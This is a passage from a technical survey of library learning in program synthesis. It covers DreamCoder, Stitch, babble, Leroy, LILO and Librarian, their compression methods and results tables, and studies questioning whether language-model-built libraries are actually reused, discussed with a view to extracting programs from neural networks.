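| List processing | 218 | list functions such as map and fold, arithmetic, tests for squares and primes | filter, maximum, nth largest |
| Text editing | 128 for training, 108 for testing | list functions, characters, fixed strings | general text-editing functions |
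| Drawing | 160 images | pen control, loops, arithmetic on angles and distances | polygons, spirals, radial symmetry |
| Block towers | 107 towers | control of a simulated hand, loops | arches, staircases, bridges |
| Text patterns | 256 columns of text | parts of regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) | formats of dates and phone numbers |
| Curve fitting | polynomials and ratios of polynomials | +, ×, ÷, adjustable constants | equations with few constants |
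| Physical laws | 60 | list functions, arithmetic | dot product, inverse-square law |
| Recursive programming | 20 | basic list operations, general recursion | map, fold, zip |

On held-out tasks, the full DreamCoder system did at least as well as every alternative in each of the first six domains. The difference was largest in drawing and tower building, where it solved nearly 100% of the tasks. Versions without abstraction or without the recognition model never exceeded 60%. In text editing, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of the test problems before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with ten minutes for each problem.

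The 2018 paper separates the contributions more finely. It gives these shares of held-out tasks solved by EC2 and its reduced versions:

| What the system learned | List processing | Text editing | Curve fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% | 4% | 37% |
| Only how often to use each original primitive | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Only the recognition model | 35% | 33% | 38% |
| Only the library | 79% | 43% | 75% |
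| Library and recognition model | 94% | 74% | 84% |

New abstractions account for most of the improvement in curve fitting. In list processing, more than half of the improvement from library learning came from adjusting the probabilities of existing primitives, which alone raised the share of tasks solved from 37% to 62%. Text editing needed both the library and the recognition model.

EC2 can also reuse fragments with gaps, but it only finds fragments that already appear in the programs as written. DreamCoder introduced the reverse steps used to rewrite programs. When Ellis and colleagues compared the two systems in 2021, rewriting helped most in list processing and gave modest gains in drawing and tower building.

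In DreamCoder's experiments, deeper libraries, in which abstractions build on other abstractions, also went with higher solve rates (a correlation of 0.79 across domains). This is weaker evidence that depth helps than it may seem, because the data points are successive cycles of the same runs, and both depth and solve rate tend to increase as a run continues.

### Starting with fewer primitives

Most of the base languages already contained useful operations for their domain. In two further experiments, Ellis and colleagues tested how much DreamCoder could learn without those operations.

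The first used 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from study sheets for American physics and medical-school entrance exams. Each task consisted of numerical data that obeyed one of the equations. The starting primitives were arithmetic and general list functions such as map and fold, with no operations for vectors. DreamCoder represented vectors as lists of numbers and learned to add them, measure their length and compute their dot product (multiply matching entries and add the results). It then built more specific abstractions from these. For example, Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electrostatic force both multiply two quantities and divide by the square of a distance, so one abstraction serves both.

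After eight cycles, DreamCoder had solved 56 of the 60 tasks (93.3%) in the best of five runs and 84.3% on average. EC2 came close, with 86.6% in its best run and 81.1% on average. These figures count the laws whose equations the systems found during learning, so they do not measure how well the libraries would transfer to new laws. Ellis and colleagues also expressed physical constants in Planck units, which shortens the equations by setting many of the constants to 1.

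The other experiment removed map and fold as well. DreamCoder started with a small subset of the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp: "if", two comparisons, addition, subtraction, the numbers 0 and 1, and operations for building lists and taking them apart. It also had one general operator that lets a function call itself. DreamCoder learned from 20 introductory programming tasks and solved all of them. It first learned fold, which reduces a list to a single result, and then unfold, which builds a list from a starting value. It defined its other recursive functions, including map, in terms of these two.

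EC2 started from the same primitives and tasks as DreamCoder but learned a different library. Its 14 functions were less general than DreamCoder's 11, and it failed on the harder tasks that combine two lists. The library a system learns therefore depends on how it looks for abstractions as well as on its starting primitives and tasks.

Starting with such a small base language took a lot of computation. The recursion experiment ran for about five days on 64 processors, or nearly a year of processor time. With richer base languages, a domain typically took about a day on 20 to 100 processors. According to Grand and colleagues, learning a single domain takes more than two CPU-months, much of it spent rediscovering basic functions that programmers already know. Ellis and colleagues recommend starting with broadly useful operations and learning specialized ones on top, and suggest that future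 systems could begin with the standard library of a modern programming language.

Later users have also written their own starting languages. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) adapted DreamCoder to ARC, a set of visual puzzles, and gave it a DSL designed for them.

### What network extraction would have to supply

DreamCoder needs a collection of related tasks that range from easy to hard. Ellis and colleagues warn that mixing easy list problems with hard graph problems would not work, because abstractions learned from the list problems would not help with the graph problems. In the 2018 paper, they ask whether assembling a good collection is any easier than designing a DSL by hand, and they expect some hand design to continue.

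The collections of programs extracted from networks are still small. MIPS produced 32 correct programs, and the decompilation of ordinary transformers succeeded on 17 tasks. DreamCoder learned from only 20 tasks in the recursion experiment, but the researchers had chosen those tasks as standard exercises in the functions it later discovered. Researchers can choose the tasks they train networks on, but they can't choose the algorithms the networks learn in the same way, and two networks trained on related tasks may use unrelated methods.

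Some of the tasks must also be solvable in the base language, because the abstraction phase has nothing to compress until the search finds some finished programs. A few easy successes may be enough, as in text editing. But many operations in the decompiled transformers remained tables of numbers or small neural networks, which contain no symbolic code for DreamCoder to share between programs. Ellis and colleagues also note that DreamCoder learns new functions but not new data types. In a network, deciding whether an internal value is a bit, an integer or a continuous quantity is often the harder part, and a researcher would still have to decide this before library learning began.

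In list processing, DreamCoder counts a program as a solution only if it reproduces every example. Under this rule, a program that matches a network on 94% of inputs scores no better than one that matches on none. For text patterns and curve fitting, DreamCoder used a softer rule that scored programs by how probable they made the data. To apply such a rule to networks, a researcher would have to choose a penalty, in bits, for each mismatch. If the penalty is too small, the search will favor short programs that ignore part of what the network does, and if it is too large, programs will grow longer to reproduce the network's noise.

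DreamCoder's most serious gap for mechanism extraction is that it scores programs only by their outputs and length. This is enough for its own tasks, such as sorting, where any correct program will do, but in mechanism extraction the program's intermediate values must also match the network's. A recognition model that had learned to group sums to the right would favor x + (y + z) even for GPT-2 small, which seemed to compute x + y first. DreamCoder keeps up to five programs per task, so it might keep the correct one too, but only if the search proposes it.

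## How does Stitch find shared fragments worth naming?

Stitch does only one of DreamCoder's jobs, finding abstractions. It takes a finished collection of programs, called a corpus, and returns new functions and a shorter version of the corpus that uses them. DreamCoder's abstraction phase rewrites every program in a huge number of ways before comparing them. Stitch avoids this by building each candidate function piece by piece and checking it against the programs as written (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2023, *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*).

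### When an abstraction pays for itself

Consider a corpus of three programs, with each operation written before its arguments:

- `(+ (* x x) 1)`
- `(+ (* y y) 3)`
- `(* 2 (+ (* z z) 5))`

In school notation, these are x² + 1, y² + 3 and 2(z² + 5). Not counting brackets, the original expressions have 5, 5 and 7 symbols, or 17 in all.

All three add something to a square, so we could define f(a, b) = `(+ (* a a) b)`. The programs become `(f x 1)`, `(f y 3)` and `(* 2 (f z 5))`, which have 11 symbols. The definition has 5, so the total is 16, one fewer than before. If we name only the square, `(* a a)`, the programs have 14 symbols and the definition has 3, so the total stays at 17.

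An abstraction reduces the total size of the code when the number of uses times the symbols saved per use exceeds the size of its definition. The three uses of f save 2 symbols each, for a total of 6, which is more than the 5 symbols in its definition. The square is also used three times but saves only 1 symbol per use, which equals the 3 symbols in its definition, so the total size stays the same.

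Stitch's utility function expresses the same rule:

U(A) = cost(P) − cost(P rewritten with A) − cost(A),

where P is the corpus and A is the abstraction's definition. The full library objective also scores how well programs fit their tasks, but Stitch can ignore this because every rewritten program unfolds to the original. In their experiments, Bowers and colleagues set the cost of each primitive or variable at 100 and the cost of each function application at 1, so the result is close to a plain count of symbols.

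The saving per use has three parts:

- A call removes the symbols in the definition that are not arguments (+ and * for f).
- It adds one symbol, the function's name.
- If an argument appears several times in the definition, the call needs only one copy of it.

For `(+ (* x x) 1)`, this gives 2 − 1 + 1 = 2. The last term grows with the size of the argument. If the program squares `(- p q)` instead of `x`, the call avoids repeating three symbols, and the total saving is 2 − 1 + 3 = 4.

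Small functions rarely shorten the code overall unless they use an argument more than once. For example, `(+ (* a b) c)` saves only one symbol per use and its definition takes five, so it needs at least six uses to give a net saving. A function with a single operation, such as `(+ a b)`, never saves anything, because the call is as long as the code it replaces.

### Filling holes

Stitch starts its search with an abstraction that is just a single hole, written `??`, which can stand for any expression. At each step, it picks a hole and tries every way of filling it with a constant, an argument of the new function, or an operation that has holes of its own. For each partial abstraction, it keeps a list of the places in the corpus that still match.

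The table lists the steps that lead to f. The last column is the combined size of all the matching places, which is an upper bound on the saving.

| Partial abstraction | Matching places | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| `??` | 17 | 41 |
| `(+ ?? ??)` | 3 | 15 |
| `(+ (* ?? ??) ??)` | 3 | 15 |
| `(+ (* a a) ??)` | 3 | 15 |

The single hole matches 17 places because each symbol begins an expression. Its bound exceeds the size of the corpus because those expressions overlap. At the last step, Stitch could fill the remaining hole with the number 1, but then only the first program would match, and the abstraction would add 2 symbols overall. Filling the hole with a second argument, b, keeps all three matches and saves 1 symbol.

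Stitch discards a partial abstraction, and everything it could grow into, if the upper bound on its saving is no higher than the best saving found so far. This never discards a better abstraction. Filling a hole can only remove matches: any place that matches `(+ (* a a) b)` also matches `(+ ?? ??)`, so the current list includes every place where a finished version could apply. Replacing an expression with a call also cannot save more than the size of the whole expression. The bound assumes that every match is removed entirely and that the definition adds no size, so the true saving is always lower.

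In our corpus, the best saving is only 1 symbol, so the bound rules out very little. But suppose a larger corpus contains 100 places where f saves 2 symbols. Naming f then saves 200 − 5 = 195 symbols. A partial abstraction that matches only three places of 20 symbols each has a bound of 60, so Stitch can discard it without filling its remaining holes. Stitch can immediately discard any partial abstraction that matches nothing, such as `(+ (+ ?? ??) ??)` in our corpus.

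Two further rules remove unnecessary arguments. If an argument has the same value at every match, Stitch writes that value into the definition. If two arguments are always equal, it merges them.

Bowers and colleagues tested these shortcuts by switching them off on eight large corpora. Without the upper bound, Stitch examined 12 to 208 times as many partial abstractions. Without the rule about constant arguments, it exceeded a 50 GB memory limit on five of the eight corpora. With all the shortcuts off, it did not finish on any of them within the limits of 90 minutes and 50 GB.

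Matches can also overlap. In `(not (not (not p)))`, the abstraction `(not (not a))` matches at both the first and second `not`, but a rewritten program can use only one match. Stitch works outwards from the smallest expressions and picks the combination of matches that saves the most.

The search finds the single abstraction with the highest utility, apart from a rare exception caused by the rule about constant arguments. It doesn't guarantee the best library, because Stitch adds one abstraction, rewrites the corpus and searches again, and the best first abstraction may not belong to the best library.

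### Speed and memory

Bowers and colleagues compared Stitch with DreamCoder on programs saved from DreamCoder's own runs in five domains: list processing, text editing, drawing, block towers and physical laws. DreamCoder could use eight processors and Stitch only one, and Stitch had to learn the same number of abstractions as DreamCoder. Stitch took tens of milliseconds per abstraction. It was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder and used less than a hundredth of the memory.

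Stitch compressed the programs at least as well as DreamCoder in four of the domains, but sometimes did worse in list processing. However, the comparison counted all symbols equally, as Stitch does, while DreamCoder optimized a score in which common functions count for less. The speed result is therefore more informative than the small differences in compression.

A second test used eight corpora of programs for technical drawings and block towers, published by Wong and colleagues in 2022. Each corpus contained 250 programs, and the average program length ranged from 76 to 189 symbols depending on the corpus. Stitch learned up to ten abstractions from 80% of the programs, and the researchers measured how much these shortened the remaining 20%. The held-out programs shrank by a factor of 2.6 to 11.6, almost as much as the programs Stitch had learned from. The average run took between 0.2 and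 77 seconds, depending on the corpus, and Stitch used less than 1 GB of memory. DreamCoder found no abstractions on these corpora, even with several hours and 256 GB of memory.

Stitch can also stop early and return the best abstraction found so far. In seven of the eight corpora, it found the best abstraction overall within the first 10% of the search.

Stitch gains some of this speed by giving up flexibility. It does not run function calls backwards, so it can miss functions such as map that take another function as an argument. Bowers and colleagues built a prototype that applies one of DreamCoder's reverse steps and then searches as Stitch does. With DreamCoder's scoring added, the prototype learned fold, unfold, map, filter and zip in 51 minutes, while DreamCoder needed four reverse steps and more than two and a half days to learn them. The prototype only approximates the saving, so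 it loses Stitch's guarantee.

### Do the abstractions help solve new tasks?

A shorter corpus does not guarantee that the new functions will be useful elsewhere. Zenkner, Dierkes and colleagues (2024), in *AbstractBeam*, tested this by adding Stitch to LambdaBeam, a program synthesizer that builds programs from small pieces and runs each piece as it goes. They learned abstractions from half of 100 handwritten list tasks, tested on the other half, and swapped the halves.

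| Test tasks | LambdaBeam | With Stitch |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, first split | 50.2% | 53.6% |
| Handwritten, second split | 36.0% | 39.6% |
| Computer-generated, first split | 53.8% | 52.6% |
| Computer-generated, second split | 51.2% | 52.4% |

The gains on handwritten tasks were statistically significant but much smaller than those in DreamCoder's experiments. Zenkner and colleagues point out that DreamCoder's list tasks include groups of tasks that differ only in a single number, such as adding 1, 2 or 3, which makes shared code easy to find. LambdaBeam's tasks were not designed to include such groups.

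On the computer-generated tasks, abstractions learned from the handwritten tasks did not significantly change the success rate and seem to have slowed the search. Among the tasks that both systems solved, the average time rose from 1.4 to 3.6 seconds, whereas on handwritten tasks it fell from 4.6 to 2.6 seconds. The two sets of tasks require different programs, and functions that a solution does not need still add choices to the search.

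### Programs that look different but compute the same thing

Suppose we add a fourth program, `(+ 7 (* w w))`, to the corpus above. It also adds a number to a square, but f does not match it because the square comes second. Stitch compares only the written form of programs and has no rule that x + y equals y + x.

Because of the missed match, naming f is no better than naming the square. The four programs have 22 symbols, and naming either function gives a total of 21. Naming f leaves all 5 symbols of the fourth program in place, while the square now has a fourth use. If Stitch could swap the two sides of the addition, the fourth program would become `(f w 7)`, and naming f would give 19.

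*babble* (Cao, Kunkel and colleagues, 2022) solves this problem by letting the user supply equations. It stores programs in an e-graph, which groups expressions known to be equal into classes. Given the equation X + Y = Y + X, babble puts `(+ 7 (* w w))` and `(+ (* w w) 7)` in the same class. Larger expressions refer to the class instead of to one of its members, so the e-graph can represent a huge number of equivalent programs without listing them.

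babble proposes abstractions by comparing pairs of expressions from the top down and putting an argument wherever they differ. For example, `(+ (* x x) 1)` and `(+ (* w w) 7)` both start with + and then *, so babble keeps these. It writes a where one has x and the other has w, and uses a again when the same pair recurs. It replaces the final pair, 1 and 7, with b, which gives `(+ (* a a) b)` as the definition of f. This method is called anti-unification, and babble applies it to whole classes of equivalent expressions so that it can pick the forms with the most in common.

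Finally, babble looks for the set of abstractions that gives the smallest total size. Because it compares whole sets, it can choose several abstractions that work well together. Trying every set would take too long, so it keeps only the most promising ones as it works through the e-graph and may miss the best set.

Cao and colleagues use the nuts-and-bolts drawings, one of the corpora on which Bowers and colleagues tested Stitch, to show how much a program's written form can matter. Some of the drawing programs scaled a shape by a factor of 1, which leaves it unchanged. The table shows the effect of deleting these steps.

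| Corpus | Original size | Compressed without equations | Compressed with equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| With redundant steps | 19,009 | 2,059 | 1,744 |
| Without redundant steps | 18,259 | 2,215 | 1,744 |

Without equations, the simpler corpus compressed worse because it lacked the redundant steps that scaled shapes by 1. Those steps gave unscaled shapes the same form as scaled ones, so one function could cover both. With an equation stating that any shape equals itself scaled by 1, babble could add such steps wherever they helped.

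Cao and colleagues suspect that the programs had redundant steps because a computer generated them from abstractions designed by people, such as "scaled polygon". If so, Stitch's large savings on these drawings come partly from recovering those abstractions.

On the other three drawing corpora, equations reduced the compressed size by a further 11% to 26%. On DreamCoder's benchmarks, babble compressed better than DreamCoder and ran 10 to 100 times faster on one processor core than DreamCoder did on eight.

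| | DreamCoder | babble | Stitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalences it uses | defining and calling functions | equations supplied by the user | none |
| How it chooses abstractions | one at a time | several together, approximately | one at a time, with a guarantee for each |
| Speed relative to DreamCoder | 1 | 10–100 | 1,000–10,000 |

Stitch's upper bound does not carry over easily to e-graphs. Two matches may come from different versions of the same program, and a version that exposes a shared fragment may be longer elsewhere. Adding up the savings from all the matches would ignore this extra length.

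Equations also bring back some dependence on human choices, because domain experts have to write them. Cao and colleagues wrote equations for only six of their nine domains, with 7 to 17 in each. An equation must also hold for every value it might apply to. For example, X + Y = Y + X is true of numbers but not of text in Python, where + joins two strings. Even a true equation could cause problems for programs taken from networks, since (x + y) + z = x + (y + z) would treat two programs with different intermediate values as the same.

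### From Lisp to Python

Stitch, babble and DreamCoder work on Lisp-like languages, where almost any piece of a program is an expression that a function can replace. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote its programs for attention heads in Python, which is less regular. *Leroy* (Bellur, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2024) adapts Stitch to a subset of Python that includes loops, conditionals and variable assignment.

Leroy converts Python programs into a Lisp-like form, runs Stitch, and translates the proposed functions back, but many of them are not valid Python. For example, Stitch may propose a comparison function that takes the operator as an argument, but Python does not allow a call such as `compare(1, 2, ==)`. Leroy rejects these functions, as well as any that cut an expression off halfway, such as an addition with only one number.

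Other proposals are valid Python but would change what the program does. Suppose a fragment sets `t = a + b` and the program uses `t` later. If the fragment moves into a function, `t` exists only inside that function, so Leroy has to add a return value. It also has to add parameters for any outside variables the function uses.

A change of variable name can cause a subtler error. Consider a function that prints its argument five times:

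```
def print5(arg):
    for x in range(5):
        print(arg)
```

This matches the form of a loop that prints x, with x as the argument. But that loop prints 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, while `print5(x)` prints one value five times. Leroy therefore rejects a call if a variable in its arguments also appears inside the function.

Bellur and colleagues tested Leroy on 122 programs from a university course on compilers. Leroy rejected 3,123 incomplete fragments, 32 functions with invalid parameters and about 42,000 fragments below a minimum size. Six abstractions remained, each used 2.5 times on average. They made the programs about 4% smaller, but the corpus grew by 1.2% when their definitions were included. The extra parameters and return values made both the functions and their calls longer.

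This was a hard test because the programs averaged only seven lines and had little in common. It does show that in Python, a function needs more uses to offset the code that makes it valid.

### Larger collections of code

Several systems apply similar methods to specialized languages. *ReLay* (2026) uses a Stitch-style search on programs that lay out analog circuits, *Library learning with e-graphs on jazz harmony* (2026) applies babble to music, and *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (2026) looks for reusable functions in numerical code.

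*Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (Kovačič, Lee and colleagues, 2025) replaces the search with a language model for ordinary Python. Its system, Librarian, groups similar programs and prompts OpenAI's o4-mini for eight ways to rewrite each group with shared functions. It discards any rewrite that passes fewer tests than the original, then keeps the remaining one with the shortest description length. Librarian calculates this length from the probability that another language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, assigns to the code, so familiar code counts as shorter than unusual code with the same number of symbols.

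On collections of 30 human-written solutions to programming contests, Librarian reduced the description length by 47%, including the library, and the number of tokens by 34%. On average, programs called each new function about five times, but 38% of the functions were used only once. Under Stitch's rule, most of these single-use functions would not save more than their definitions add. Librarian scores whole rewrites instead of single functions, so it can keep a poor function alongside good ones.

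Librarian also loses the guarantee that a rewritten program unfolds to the original. The rewritten solutions passed more tests than the originals, so some of them must behave differently. Such changes are welcome in contest code, but they would be errors in a description of a network, which should reproduce the network's mistakes.

Kovačič and colleagues also gave whole repositories to coding agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini and asked them to move shared code into a library. In the published results, small repositories grew to between 1.9 and 9.1 times their original length by the same measure, and large ones to between 1.2 and 1.8 times. Language models wrote these repositories for the benchmark, so the code in them may not resemble code that people have maintained for years.

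Newer models are better at designing libraries. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to write a library from a list of required features, then had other models write programs with it. They scored each library by how correct and simple those programs were. Libraries by Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48.9, slightly above the 46.6 for established libraries written by people. But the models started from a feature list instead of existing programs, so the test doesn't show whether they can now compress a large codebase without changing what it does.

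## What do language models add to library learning, and are the learned functions reused?

Stitch can find a shared fragment in milliseconds, but only in programs that have already been written. DreamCoder writes its own programs, but slowly. LILO, by Grand and colleagues, uses a language model to write many of the programs, Stitch to find abstractions in them, and a language model to name those abstractions so that later programs can use them.

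### How LILO works

Each of LILO's tasks has a description in English as well as examples of inputs and outputs. In the string-editing domain, one description is "if there is d replace that with y". Each round has four steps:

1. LILO prompts a language model with the functions in the library, a sample of solved tasks with their programs, and the description of an unsolved task. The model writes four programs per prompt, with up to four prompts per task. LILO runs these programs on the task's examples and keeps those that give the right outputs.
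2. DreamCoder's search, guided by a recognition model, looks for further solutions.
3. Stitch compresses all the solutions, adding up to ten abstractions with at most three arguments each. LILO rebuilds the library from the base language in every round, so it can drop abstractions that looked good early on but turned out to be poor.
4. A language model receives the definition of each abstraction, with up to ten examples of its use, and writes a name and a short description. Grand and colleagues call this step AutoDoc.

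For example, several string-editing tasks involve vowels. The language model had learned in training which letters are vowels, so it wrote programs containing `(or 'a' (or 'e' (or 'i' (or 'o' 'u'))))`. Stitch turned this fragment into an abstraction, and AutoDoc named it `vowel_regex`. Later programs could represent a consonant as `(not vowel_regex)`. A search without this knowledge would have had to find the right five letters among 26⁵ (about 12 million) combinations.

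The prompt in the first step omits the input-output examples, so the language model depends entirely on the description. A trained network does not come with descriptions of what its parts do, so researchers would have to supply them, as Hayes and colleagues did when they gave Claude a summary of each attention head's behavior.

### Solve rates

Grand and colleagues tested LILO in three domains: string editing (REGEX, 500 test tasks), questions about scenes of simple objects (CLEVR, 103) and line drawings (LOGO, 111). The table shows the percentage of test tasks solved, as the mean and standard deviation of three runs.

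| | REGEX | CLEVR | LOGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder, with access to the descriptions | 43.9 ± 1.5 | 94.5 ± 2.4 | 28.5 ± 13.8 |
| Language model alone | 76.1 ± 12.0 | 88.7 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 8.1 |
| Language model and search, no library | 76.6 ± 13.0 | 96.4 ± 0.6 | 37.8 ± 6.8 |
| LILO | 77.1 ± 14.1 | 96.8 ± 3.1 | 49.0 ± 22.2 |

LILO had the highest mean in every domain, but little of this came from the library, as the last two rows show. Adding a library to the language model and search raised the mean by less than one percentage point on REGEX and CLEVR. It added 11 points on LOGO, but this depended heavily on a single run. LILO's best run solved 73.9% of the drawing tasks, and the other two averaged about 36%.

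An earlier system, LAPS (Wong and colleagues, 2021), also did better on LOGO. Its best version solved 82.0% of the same test tasks on average. LAPS learned to translate between descriptions and programs from scratch, using a small statistical model.

These experiments used OpenAI's Codex to write the programs and GPT-3.5 Turbo to write the documentation, and both models are now outdated. Current models would presumably solve many more of these tasks without a library, so the differences between rows are more informative than the solve rates.

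In the main experiments, the descriptions came from templates that closely followed the correct programs. Grand and colleagues also tried descriptions written by people, which were much less consistent; one annotator described a snowflake drawing only as "boomerang". With the human-written descriptions, the language model alone solved 63.1% of the CLEVR tasks and 8.1% of the LOGO tasks. Adding search raised these figures to 93.2% and 16.8%, and the full LILO system reached 94.8% and 30.0%. The library therefore seems to have helped with drawings here too, although three runs are very few.

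### Why unnamed functions made the language model worse

Stitch labels its abstractions with numbers, such as `fn_42`. When Grand and colleagues first gave these unnamed functions to the language model, the model solved fewer tasks. The next table leaves out the search step, so it shows how the library affects the language model alone.

| Mean % of test tasks solved | REGEX | CLEVR | LOGO |
|---|---|---|---|
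| No library | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Library with unnamed functions | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
| Library with names and descriptions | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |

On REGEX, the mean fell by 22.9 points. Grand and colleagues report a drop of 30.6 points, which is the difference between the best runs. Their explanation is that a language model infers what a function does partly from its name. Rewriting the example programs with labels such as `fn_42` shortens them but removes this information.

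Documenting the library functions with names and descriptions recovered 9.7 of the 22.9 points lost on REGEX and most of the small loss on CLEVR, but nothing on LOGO. Even then, the language model did worse with the library than without it in all three domains, sometimes slightly and sometimes by a lot. The full LILO system avoids this loss because its other search doesn't use names and benefits from useful functions to combine.

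A library that compresses a set of extracted programs well could therefore still make a language model worse at proposing the next one.

### Correct code with wrong descriptions

AutoDoc sometimes describes a function incorrectly. The table gives examples from the published libraries.

| Function | Part of the description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| `double_length_loop_move_rotate` (LOGO) | "each iteration doubling the length of the turtle's movement" | draws a polygon whose sides are all two units long |
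| `turtle_snowflake_with_arms` (LOGO) | "The angle by which the lines are rotated increases with each iteration" | turns by the same amount before each arm |
| `filter_objects_by_material` (CLEVR) | "have the specified material" | always keeps the metal objects, with no way to specify another material |
| `split_fullstring` (REGEX) | "substrings separated by periods" | splits a word into its letters |

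The "turtle" is the pen in LOGO drawings. Grand and colleagues point out the problems with the two LOGO functions, and the other two are apparent from the definitions and usage examples they published.

The last error comes from the symbol `'.'`, which stands for any character in this language. GPT-3.5 Turbo treated it as a full stop. AutoDoc includes earlier descriptions in its prompt when it documents the next function, so a mistake in one description can be repeated in later ones. Six of the ten descriptions in the REGEX library mention periods. In the LOGO library, the model reused its description of the snowflake function word for word for another function.

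These mistakes don't change what the programs compute, but a reader who trusts the names would misunderstand correct programs. The same could happen with a program extracted from a network. An interchange intervention tests the code but not the names, so researchers would have to check each name against the function's definition.

Some of the programs LILO accepted do not do what the task asks. For "if the word starts with consonant replace that with i", it accepted a program that always replaces the first letter. The program passed, presumably because all the example words started with consonants.

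### Testing the library on its own

Grand and colleagues also tested the libraries without a language model. They froze each library and ran the same search with it, using the same time limit and no descriptions, so only the library differed.

| Mean % of test tasks solved | REGEX | CLEVR | LOGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base language | 22.0 | 29.1 | 0.9 |
| DreamCoder's library | 41.6 | 91.6 | 30.6 |
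| Library built afterwards from the language model's solutions | 43.0 | 89.6 | 27.3 |
| LILO's library | 64.3 | 92.6 | 41.1 |

The search solved fewer than 1 in 100 drawing tasks with the base language, but about 4 in 10 with LILO's library. This is much stronger evidence for learned functions than the results in the first table. However, the training and test tasks came from the same source, so they had many parts in common. The result therefore shows only that a library helps with new tasks similar to the training tasks.

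For the third row, the language model solved the training tasks without a library, and Stitch compressed its solutions once at the end. This gave most of the benefit on CLEVR and LOGO, so a useful library doesn't require repeated rounds of searching and compressing. That is encouraging for anyone who already has a finished collection of extracted programs.

GPT-4 was also tested as a replacement for Stitch. Only 19% of the 5,250 functions it proposed were valid code, and the valid ones hardly shortened the programs, while Stitch reduced their length by a factor of 1.5 to 3.5. GPT-4's poor results were partly due to the limitations of 2023 models working in an unfamiliar language. Two years later, o4-mini succeeded at a similar task in Librarian.

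### Libraries that nobody reuses

Other systems use the language model, rather than a compression algorithm, to choose what goes in the library. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, counted how often two such systems for mathematics reused what they had learned.

The first, LEGO-Prover, turns informal proofs into formal ones for Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. One process attempts the problems, while another proves lemmas (smaller results that a longer proof can use) and modifies them to make them more useful. LEGO-Prover learned over 20,000 lemmas. The prompts for the final, successful attempts included 1,233 of these, and only one appeared word for word in two proofs. To allow for small changes, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also looked for lemmas with the same name. Six names appeared in two proofs, and none in more than two.

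The second system, TroVE, writes Python programs to answer questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. It writes fifteen programs per question and chooses the most common answer. Five of the programs use only standard functions, five define a new helper function, and five can call helpers from the library. After 3,201 questions, the library contained 15 functions. Correct solutions reused them only three times, calling a test for perfect squares once and a test for prime numbers twice.

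LEGO-Prover and TroVE had both been reported to be more accurate than simpler methods, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tested whether the improvement depended on sharing lemmas or functions between problems. In a small test with 12 problems and two runs, they gave LEGO-Prover a separate lemma store for each problem, and it solved only one problem fewer than with a shared store. For TroVE, they replaced the five programs that could use the library with more programs of the other two kinds. Accuracy rose in three of four subjects, and the increase was statistically significant in two. In number theory, for example, it rose from 25.8% to 29.0%.

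### Comparisons with equal computing budgets

In *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) traced TroVE's higher accuracy than plain program writing to its larger number of attempts per question. The original comparison gave TroVE 20% and plain program writing 12%. When they also let the plain method write fifteen programs per question, it reached 24%. TroVE scored 22% in their reproduction and 25% after they corrected an error in how it chose its final answer. The remaining one-point difference was not significant.

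Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, repeated the LEGO-Prover study with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o3-mini. They distinguished use, where a lemma appears in one proof, from reuse, where it appears in at least two. With GPT-4o mini, 13 of 189 successful proofs contained a lemma from the prompt word for word, and 47 contained a lemma's name. No lemma appeared word for word in two proofs, and only one lemma's name did.

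A lemma could still help if the system adapted it. To test this, the researchers measured how much of each lemma they would have to delete or replace before it appeared in a proof. Lemmas from the prompt resembled at least one proof more closely than other lemmas in the library did, but they were no more likely to resemble two proofs. The system seems to have written lemmas that suited one problem and used them only for that problem.

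LEGO-Prover also costs more per attempt than Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method that asks the model for a formal proof directly. The estimated cost was about 6 times as high with GPT-4o and 14 times as high with o3-mini. On a fifth of the test problems, LEGO-Prover with GPT-4o solved 29.3% and Draft-Sketch-Prove 23.1% when each had 50 attempts. With equal budgets, LEGO-Prover solved only 23.8%. On the full test set with GPT-4o mini, LEGO-Prover solved fewer problems than Draft-Sketch-Prove even with equal numbers of attempts (25.8% against 35.9%).

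Berlot-Attwell and colleagues leave open the possibility that language models can learn a library. In the 2024 paper, they suspect that MATH offers little to reuse, because its questions vary widely and Python's standard packages already cover what those questions share. In the 2025 paper, they recommend tests based on a known library, so researchers can be sure there is something reusable to find. They also suggest leaving the compression to an algorithm, as LILO does.

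Their criticism applies less to LILO's library than to LEGO-Prover's or TroVE's. Stitch adds a function only if it shortens the collection of programs, so the function must appear in several of them. The test with frozen libraries also gave every library the same search time. But the criticism still applies to any claim that the library helps the language model. Sesterhenn and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Li and Ellis in which a language model trained further on suitable programs and sampled many times clearly outperformed LILO.

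### More successful reuse, and newer agents

Librarian shows that language models can write functions that help with new tasks. Kovačič and colleagues added Librarian's selection by description length to ReGAL, an earlier system in which a language model rewrites programs to share functions. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, this raised the share of held-out drawing tasks solved from 49.3% to 69.9% and the share of date problems solved from 90.2% to 94.7%. The tasks in both sets are simple and have much in common, which may not be true of MATH.

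A model may not call a function even if the function is good. In the same study, Claude Code sometimes wrote a library, imported it into the right files, and then wrote the same code again instead of using it.

Researchers are still developing loops like LILO's. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), a language model writes programs, and a Stitch-style compression step looks for patterns they share. The system sets a minimum for how much a function must shorten the code, so it can reject functions that remove only a symbol or two.

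Most of the newer evidence about reuse concerns "skills", which are packages of instructions and supporting files that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. They are not learned functions, but they have similar problems:

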